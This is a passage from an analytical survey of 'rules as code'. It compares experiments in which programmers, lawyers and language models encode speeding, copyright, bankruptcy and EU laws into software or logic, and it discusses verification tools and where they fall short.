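Most of the encodings described so far were each written by one team, so it is hard to tell how much of an encoding came from the law and how much from the team. A few researchers have had several people encode the same legal text and compared the results.

### One commute and 52 ticketing programs

A speed limit looks easy to encode because software only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working independently, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at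 West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks and a file of the speed limits along the route.

The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

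A hypothetical drive shows how reasonable programs can produce such different results. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and the sensor takes a reading every second. The car does 53 mph for 40 seconds on a downhill stretch. Later it does 59 mph for 90 seconds, except for one second at 50 mph halfway through.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One per reading above the limit | 130 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
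| One per stretch, ignoring dips of under ten seconds | 2 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |

A sensor that took ten readings a second would raise the top figure to 1,300 and leave the others unchanged.

A speed limit sets a maximum speed, but it does not determine how many offences a driver commits by speeding for two minutes. Police officers rarely have to decide this, because they take a radar reading and write one ticket. Some tolerance is also practical, because on the recorded commute hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to the limit.

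The differences between the groups partly reflect their instructions, so differences among programmers with the same instructions are better evidence that an encoding depends on who writes it. The programmers were students without legal training, working with data from one car. Programs still differed within the group given the reviewed specification, even though that group had the kind of guidance a real police force would presumably provide by choosing a tolerance and writing it into the contract.

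In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), the same researchers, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, later argued that legislators write laws on the assumption that officials will show some leniency. They want governments that automate one stage of enforcement to preserve human effort at another. For example, if cameras detect every speeding car, an officer might still decide whether to send each ticket. This would restore discretion, but officers can also use it to treat similar drivers differently, which automation could have prevented.

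Officials sometimes change a clear rule on purpose when they automate it. Baseball's rulebook sets the top and bottom of the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees as he prepares to swing, while the major league's automated system uses fixed percentages of his height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this gap as deliberate. The percentages are easier to measure, but a batter who crouches no longer gets a smaller zone.

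### Three encoders and one copyright act

An experienced encoder reportedly encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, so a long statute needs several encoders whose work fits together. In late 2020, Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley tested how well encoders' work fits together, using Australia's Copyright Act. Their three participants were research assistants with legal training who had already worked together on an encoding project. They wrote in Turnip, a language with defeasible rules and deontic operators.

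In the first week, each participant spent up to 7.5 hours alone encoding four sections, which let people use copyrighted works for study, criticism, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, the participants met for two hours and agreed on a list of predicates. They then separately encoded three sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. A program compared each pair of encodings by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number of items per encoding.

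| | Week 1, without discussion | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared predicates, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Shared predicates, after cleaning | 40% | 85% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Shared rules, after cleaning | 17% | 39% |

The researchers "cleaned" the encodings by removing words such as "the" from predicate names, putting verbs into the present tense and repairing rules that would not run. This alone raised the first week's figure for predicates from 4% to 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about names.

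The meeting probably helped, but the study can't show by how much. The participants left it with an agreed list of predicates, so the higher figure for predicates partly measures whether they used the list. The figures for rules are a better test, but the two weeks covered different sections, and the second week's may have been easier to encode the same way. With three participants, one person's habits could also have shifted the averages a lot.

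The program also compared wording rather than meaning. If one encoder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, the program finds no shared rule, although the two versions always agree. Encodings can also match closely in structure but disagree on many cases. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) found such pairs among encodings by language models in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, using a solver to search for facts on which two encodings reach different results.

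Some differences between the Australian encoders did concern the law. One participant encoded "research or study" as a single predicate. Another used separate predicates for research and study, which fits better with a court decision that had considered them one at a time. The Act also lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three participants encoded these as statements without the obligation operator, so this encoding omits the duty to consider them.

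### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

None of the Australian participants was a professional programmer, and the West Point students had no legal training. An obvious remedy is to put a programmer and a lawyer on the same team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 19 computer scientists and six law students, all from or living near one American university. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The 15 teams had up to five hours to build a web page that asks people about their debts and tells them how part of section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code applies.

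The section lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The excerpt covered debts from fraud or theft, child support and alimony, and certain educational debts. A court can cancel the educational debts, however, if repayment would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan must pay the child support but may still get the loan canceled.

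Only two of the 15 programs got this structure right, one from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six mixed teams. Some programs ended their questions as soon as the user mentioned child support, so they never covered student loans. Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this reading didn't seem right but seemed to match the text.

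On the mixed teams, most mistakes seem to have arisen when the law student passed their knowledge to the programmer. Several law students explained the law correctly aloud, then wrote outlines without specifying whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes". The programmers treated the outlines as final and guessed at what was missing. On half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program.

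As with the speeding tickets, the encoders had to decide what unit the rule applies to. The bankruptcy provision applies to each debt, but many programs applied it to the debtor. Vague words had little to do with these errors. Encoders can easily overlook the choice of unit because nothing in the text looks doubtful.

The teams also differed in how they treated "undue hardship", which is vague. Most American appeals courts follow the *Brunner* test, under which they consider whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, whether any inability to do so is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. Others consider all the circumstances, an approach that tends to be more lenient.

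| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | Mixed (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked users whether it applied to them | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left it out, so no educational debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Replaced it with a stricter, more precise test | 0 | 5 |
| Told users to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Six teams left the term for a person to decide, as the HIPAA encodings did with their subjective predicates. This preserves the law only if that person knows how to apply the term. The HIPAA encodings put those questions to an auditor, but the six teams put theirs to a debtor who may never have heard of the *Brunner* test.

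The law students recognised the vagueness but believed that software needs sharp categories. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people living above it. Software doesn't require this strictness, since a program can check for twice the poverty line just as easily. Escher and colleagues suggest that encoding may tend to make law harsher, but six teams are too few to establish that.

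The participants were overconfident in their programs. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put their program on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted use on a website, and none accepted use by court clerks.

The experiment doesn't settle whether mixed teams do better than others, because one success in six and one in nine are too close to tell apart. The participants were students or recent graduates who had one afternoon to work and no later round of review. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of nonprofits and weekend coding events, and warn against applying the results to companies that refine tax software over decades.

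### Agreement on which words are open-textured

Encoders could at least flag the doubtful words before they start, if they can agree on which words are doubtful. Clement Guitton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 26 people, who marked open-textured terms in legal texts. The participants' agreement averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four people were enough to flag roughly the same clauses as a much larger group.

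This is encouraging, and it suggests that reviewing the text before encoding it would take little effort. However, these people knew what they were looking for, whereas none of the nine teams of computer scientists in the bankruptcy experiment recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Readers who agree that a term is open to interpretation may also disagree about how to apply it. Such a review would probably not have flagged "any debt", the phrase that most of the 15 teams handled wrongly.

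### Governments that publish law as code

Some governments have begun to publish official encodings of their own laws, a practice called "rules as code". They can encode an existing statute or draft the text and the code together. New South Wales published a regulation on community gaming as both text and code in 2020. *Towards a Flexiformal Legal Domain Model (FlexiLDM)*, by Basaran and Kohlhase, calls "Law as Code" a buzzword and reports that Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation is spending millions of euros on encoding legislation.

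One argument for drafting both together is that encoding exposes mistakes while legislators can still correct them. The researchers who encoded the American bank privacy law found its loophole for second recipients of data more than ten years after Congress passed the law, when closing the loophole required an amendment. If the drafters had written the formula themselves, they could have closed it by adding a few words to the bill.

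The other main argument for a single official program is that everyone would use the same interpretation. The speeding experiment supports this, since the same driver would at least get the same number of tickets in every town. The bankruptcy experiment shows the risk, since 13 of the 15 programs were wrong. If a government had adopted one of those, every debtor in the country would have received the same wrong advice.

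The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver raise the more basic objection that code removes the delay between a rule and its effect. A statute has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. In the meantime, the people affected can propose another reading, and a court can choose between the readings. With code, the programmer has already chosen an interpretation, and the computer applies it at once. Hildebrandt says this freezes the future, because the code applies an old interpretation to cases that nobody had considered. Diver argues that the delay protects people, even though it looks like inefficiency.

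Supporters reply that an official encoding is only one reading, which courts can overrule. They can add that agencies already run encodings the public never sees, and publishing them would make them easier to challenge. This is a good answer to the complaint that the code hides an interpretation, but a weaker one to the complaint about timing. Witt and colleagues point out that Australian courts can interpret a statute only in a real dispute, so no court can approve an encoding before an agency uses it.

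Australia's "robodebt" system shows what can happen in the meantime. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight and so to owe money. Critics had identified the averaging by early 2017, and a tribunal member ruled against it in individual cases that year. The government did not appeal those rulings, but it kept the system running and conceded only in November 2019 that such debts were unlawful. It later settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion.

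Robodebt was not a rules-as-code project, and the government never published its code. But critics already knew about the averaging, so publishing the code would probably have achieved little by itself. People needed a way to stop the debt notices during the dispute.

### Ways to make encodings more faithful

The most common recommendation is to use joint teams of lawyers and programmers, but the evidence favours close cooperation over just adding a lawyer. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student read court decisions aloud and learned what each program file did, while the programmer asked questions about the cases. The law student's final instructions were nearly code. One team of computer scientists also got the structure right, after one partner looked up the law and challenged the other's reading.

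A programming language that lawyers can read may help. In a user study reported in *Catala* (2021), French lawyers understood a section of the US tax code written in Catala much better after 15 minutes of questions and answers. Many still would not certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more. *Catala* attributes this to their unfamiliarity with American tax law, which suggests a reviewer needs to know the statute as well as the language.

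Another remedy is to record each interpretive choice. The Australian encoders put an asterisk in the description of any predicate that needed human judgment, sometimes with a note to consult the case law. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) argue that the step from text to rules already contains an explanation of the rules, and offer a method for working through it. Such records would help anyone who wants to challenge an encoding. But encoders can record only the choices they notice, and most of the bankruptcy teams did not notice that they had chosen between the debtor and the debt.

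Independent encodings can reveal choices that nobody noticed. If an agency had two people encode a provision separately, a solver like the one Vernie and Grabmair use could find cases on which the versions differ, and a lawyer could decide those cases. This would double the encoding work and miss any mistake both people made, but it would have caught many of the differences in the speeding experiment before any driver received a ticket.

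Some researchers have also reconsidered what makes an encoding faithful. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that encoders used to aim for a literal translation, which researchers now question. A similar problem arises in translating law between human languages, where the nearest word can have the wrong legal meaning. In an example from Basaran and Kohlhase, English speakers translate the German *Mord* as "murder", but under German law *Mord* also requires a reprehensible motive, manner or purpose.

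Witt and colleagues apply this approach by having encoders follow the steps an Australian court would. The encoders read the words in the context of the whole Act, consider its purpose, and then write code, which they test against decided cases. This should prevent mistakes such as borrowing a definition of hardship from disability law. It helps less where courts disagree, as they do about undue hardship, because an encoder who aims for the law's actual effect still has to choose which court to follow.

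Basaran and Kohlhase would avoid some of these choices by formalising only part of the text. They leave the hardest legal terms in ordinary language, so nobody has to settle in advance what an open-textured word means, and they attach machine-readable labels to the rest. Each label identifies one legal concept, so German *Mord* and English *murder* get different labels. Their glossary, mainly of German civil law, has almost 900 such concepts. Readers can point at a term to see its definition, and software can do some simple reasoning with the labelled parts.

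The method is experimental, and Basaran and Kohlhase do not test whether two people would label the same text alike. It also gives less help to someone who needs a decision. The bankruptcy team took a similar approach when it sent users with student loans to a lawyer. This avoided misstating the law on undue hardship, but many people use such a website because they cannot afford a lawyer.

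## Language models that translate legal text into logic

The AI Act fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal, so a person encoding four or five pages a day would need six or seven weeks to finish. Language models have made a first draft far cheaper. Vernie and Grabmair had nine models from early 2026 each encode ten provisions of EU law, and the whole experiment used about 5 million tokens, which would cost at most a few hundred dollars at commercial rates. But someone still has to decide what the law means and check that the formulas match it, and those two tasks account for most of the remaining cost.

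### Extracting obligations from three EU laws

Some researchers use models only to find and sort a law's duties. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in EU Regulation?*, applied Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Their pipeline, built mainly at the University of Bologna, has four steps:

1. **Find.** Ordinary software splits the law into paragraphs and keeps every sentence with a word such as "shall", "must" or "has to".
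2. **Filter.** The model decides whether each sentence states a duty or a prohibition, and gives a reason. It should discard "The Board shall be composed of one representative per Member State", which sets up an institution.
3. **Split.** The model divides each duty into its bearer, the action, the thing acted on, the standard to meet, any conditions and the beneficiary. It also labels each part as coming from the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited article or its own background knowledge.
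4. **Store.** Software groups similar terms, such as "provider" and "prospective provider", and puts the duties in a searchable graph. A user can then look up everything a provider owes to a particular authority.

In the AI Act, the model classed 603 of 729 candidate sentences as obligations and 31 as prohibitions.

Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*. Article 61(2) requires consent to take part in a test of an AI system to be "dated and documented", but the sentence doesn't specify who must do this. The model named "the provider or its legal representative" and labelled the answer as background knowledge. Such labels help a lawyer decide which parts of the output to check first.

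Legal experts marked the model's output right or wrong for about 30 sentences from each law, with no reference answers prepared beforehand. Two experts marked each sentence, and an output counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this measure, the filter was right 84% of the time. The model identified conditions correctly in 89% of cases for the AI Act but only 45% for the GDPR.

The 45% figure mostly reflects disagreement between the experts. They agreed on 48% of these outputs, so they jointly rejected only about 3% and split on the other 52%. In the later study, which covered 60 sentences of the AI Act, a fifth expert settled the disagreements, after which the filter was 93% accurate and the conditions were 97% accurate.

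Galli and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the experts. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.29 for the filter and close to zero for several parts of the split, which they interpret as systematic disagreement. This doesn't follow, because alpha can be near zero even when experts nearly always agree, if they accept almost every output.

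Checking the pipeline's outputs cannot reveal duties it missed, such as those drafted without any of the keywords. The graph also has no separate place for deadlines or for "and" and "or", and it leaves out contrary-to-duty obligations. It works as an index to the law, but software could not use it to check a log.

### A model's rules against an expert's

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models turn legal text into rules that software can execute. They tested the models on the complaint-handling part of an Australian telecoms code, which experts had already encoded as 52 rules. The best overall was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on 44 other passages from the same encoding. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, covering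 69% of the expert rules.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. However, the score measures how closely the output matches one expert encoding, which is itself an interpretation. For example, one clause requires a phone company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The expert rules covered only the unhappy customer, so some models lost marks for covering both.

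Other mismatches were real mistakes. The code lets a company close a complaint if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a predicate for compliance with those clauses, but wrote no rule that could make it true. They also gave one fact several names, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which software treats as unrelated.

A list of agreed predicates should help, as it did for the human encoders of Australia's Copyright Act. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared models' output with 95 decision programs in official use under a Dutch planning law. When the models also received the required inputs and outputs, their programs were 37% to 54% more similar to the official ones. But an expert has to specify those inputs and outputs. When Horner and colleagues simply gave models the predicate names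 they had used earlier, the models applied them where they didn't belong.

### Errors that a solver misses

A model's translation can go wrong in three ways, which the AI Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents can illustrate.

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula does not parse | A bracket is missing | A parser, every time |
| It parses but means something else | The 15 days run from the incident, not from the provider's awareness of it | A test case, a second encoding or a careful reader |
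| It settles an open-textured term without saying so | "Serious" becomes "requires a hospital stay" | A reader who compares it with the law, or a second encoding that settled the term differently |

A solver works out what follows from the formulas it receives, without access to the law itself. A formula that starts a deadline at the incident is as consistent as one that starts it at awareness of the incident, so the solver reports no error. It can detect a mistranslation only if the resulting formula contradicts another or can never apply. The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) therefore uses fixed checks for syntax, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second language model to check the meaning.

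Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that a formula translates the law correctly. A provider that notices an incident at once and reports it three days later has complied under either version of the deadline. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trained a model specifically to detect wrong translations that still lead to the right verdict.

Adding more models as reviewers has limits too. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, one model drafted a scenario, a rule and a list of facts, and four others scored the scenario, format, logic and law out of 100. A draft went on to human review if its average score exceeded 70. A draft that scored 0 for law could therefore still pass with an average of 75 if its other three scores were perfect.

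Human reviewers then found drafts that were logically sound but legally wrong. One draft correctly allowed a medical service to examine factory workers' health data, but wrongly extended this permission to their employer's personnel department. The model had treated the health programme as one unit, whereas the GDPR requires a separate assessment for each organisation.

Another draft concerned a pharmacy's marketing emails. The GDPR lets a company rely on its legitimate interests unless the customer's interests or rights override them, so someone has to weigh the two. The drafting model entered "rights_not_overriding_legitimate_interests" as a fact, although the customer had left the box for marketing emails unticked. The reviewing models did not reject it. Keeping an open-textured condition as a predicate is therefore not enough if a model can set its value without anyone noticing.

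The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because its reviewers chose 120 relatively unambiguous drafts from the 400 that had passed. The models did best on rights with explicit triggers, such as the right to take one's data to another service.

A solver is more useful when it has two encodings to compare. Vernie and Grabmair obtained 304 pairs with enough structure in common, and about half of them gave different results for at least one possible case. One such case was a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The AI Act prohibits this system under four models' encodings but not under four others. A more capable model would not remove the ambiguity, because the Act's exception for law enforcement can be read as covering all such categorization or only the categorization of lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about the exception.

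Two other encodings differed on when a consumer contract term is unfair. Both used one example of a non-negotiated term as the full definition, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes a different test, under which a formula is faithful if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. The test should catch an "and" mistranslated as an "or", and the verifier can also abstain. But if both readings of the police exception are admissible, both formulas would pass, and a police force would still not know whether it may use the system.

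### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Companies already use this kind of translation to check chatbots' answers against written policies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the checks on a mortgage policy. The user uploads a document of up to about 100 pages, and the service turns it into variables, such as the credit score, and rules that connect them. The user then tests and corrects the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) traces the method to research that uses language models to translate text into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers.

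Suppose a bank grants a mortgage exactly when the applicant pays at least 20% of the price up front and has a credit score of at least 680. Whenever the chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the question and answer into logic, and the solver checks them against the rules.

| What the customer wrote | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25% up front, score 700 | You qualify | Valid: the rules imply it |
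| 10% up front, score 700 | You qualify | Invalid: the rules contradict it |
| 25% up front, no score given | You qualify | Satisfiable: it depends on the score |

For an invalid answer, the service also returns the rules the answer contradicts, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckInvalidFinding*. If its confidence in the translation is below a threshold the user sets, it reports an ambiguous translation and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the user's descriptions of the variables the most important factor in translation accuracy.

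AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but its launch post does not describe the test behind this figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. "Up to" suggests a best result, not an average. By the 2025 description, the figure concerns the chatbot's answers and doesn't measure whether the rules match the bank's document, or whether the document matches the law. If the service had translated "at least 20%" as "more than 20%", the solver would consistently turn away customers who pay exactly 20%.

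AWS also promises "provable assurance", but the proof covers only the solver's step, which comes after the translation. This limit matters most for open-textured terms. If the bank lets customers postpone payments in cases of "serious hardship", the rules need a variable for hardship, and the translation has to set it from what the customer typed. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), which promotes the service, warns that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment.

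### Human review before compilation

In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) have people settle the interpretation before any software runs. For each obligation, compliance staff write and approve a short structured record of the kind of event covered, what the evidence must contain and any threshold. A compiler then turns the record into a check, and the same record always produces the same check. The AI system has to output structured evidence with each decision, and software runs the checks on that evidence. Sharma and Kunkel say their method does not automate legal interpretation.

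Sharma and Kunkel tested the compiler on software that divides computing time between research groups. In 24 runs on handmade evidence, the checks detected the planted failures. A decision without an explanation failed the EU checks but passed the US and Chinese ones. The runs show that the compiler works, but not that the records express the AI Act correctly. The fairness check, for example, divides the difference between two groups' hours by the larger figure. If one group gets 100 hours and the other 70, the disparity is 30%, even if the second group asked for only 70. Sharma and Kunkel call this measure a simplified proxy.

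A lawyer reviewing the record at this stage can catch silent choices, because a threshold is easier to read there than in code. Some mistakes are still easy to miss, such as naming the wrong kind of event, which produces a check that never applies and so never fails. Sharma and Kunkel recommend an automatic safeguard against this.

The method also requires people to write the records, so language models save much less work. A model could draft the records, but reviewers might then approve a draft because it reads well. The faulty GDPR formula on demonstrating consent, for example, had a fluent English paraphrase that hid its error.

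### Letting a model apply the law directly

Developers can also skip the translation into logic and give a model the legal text and the facts. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this "policy-as-prompt" and describes it as the dominant approach when models judge cases against written criteria.

*Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) tests a system made of four copies of a language model on a Japanese privacy rule. Under the rule, a business may not use personal data beyond its stated purpose without consent, apart from listed exceptions. Three copies examined the legal text, the business context and the privacy risks, and the fourth made the decision. The paper compares this system with a single copy of the model on 200 invented cases, 50 of each of four types.

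| Type of case | Single model: correct | Four models: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly unlawful | 100% | 100% |
| Lawful because of consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All | 51% | 72% |

The single model evidently called almost everything unlawful, and most of the improvement came from correcting this. Both systems did worse than a coin toss on the ambiguous cases. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The ambiguous cases would be a problem for any model, though, because the researchers had to choose the "correct" answers themselves.

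Some legal scholars see direct application as more than a shortcut. Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, who set out a programme of "legal alignment" in 2026, want AI systems to follow the law's content and use lawyers' methods of interpreting it. A model that interprets a statute in light of its purpose would be doing roughly what a judge does.

Logic is more consistent than language models. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, but Horner and colleagues got varying output from models even with settings meant to prevent it. A model can also change its answer when a user objects, as one AI Act compliance chatbot did. In 2025 Luxi He, Peter Henderson and colleagues tried two remedies from legal practice. They rewrote ambiguous principles, as a legislature might, and gave models rules of interpretation like those courts use. Both remedies made a panel of models agree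 more often, though models can agree on a wrong answer. Logic loses much of its consistency if a model supplies the facts.

A solver can list exactly which rules led to its verdict. A model's written reasons are easier to read, but they may not be what produced its answer. In the pharmacy example, however, the solver's explanation would start from the premise that the customer's rights don't override the company's interests. The customer would want to know why anyone thought so, and the answer from a model that applied the law directly would at least include a reason she could dispute.

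A language model that applies the legal text directly can follow the law's purpose more closely than a logical formula can. Given the reason for a park's ban on vehicles, a model can allow a truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial, while a formula needs an exception written in advance. But the same freedom would let a company's model decide that marketing emails benefit customers, and nobody could predict its decisions from a published rule.

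Developers can combine ordinary software with language models. For the AI Act's reporting duty, software could count the 15 days while several models each judge whether an injury is serious and give reasons. A person should review every case where the models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The sample is needed because the models may share the same mistake.
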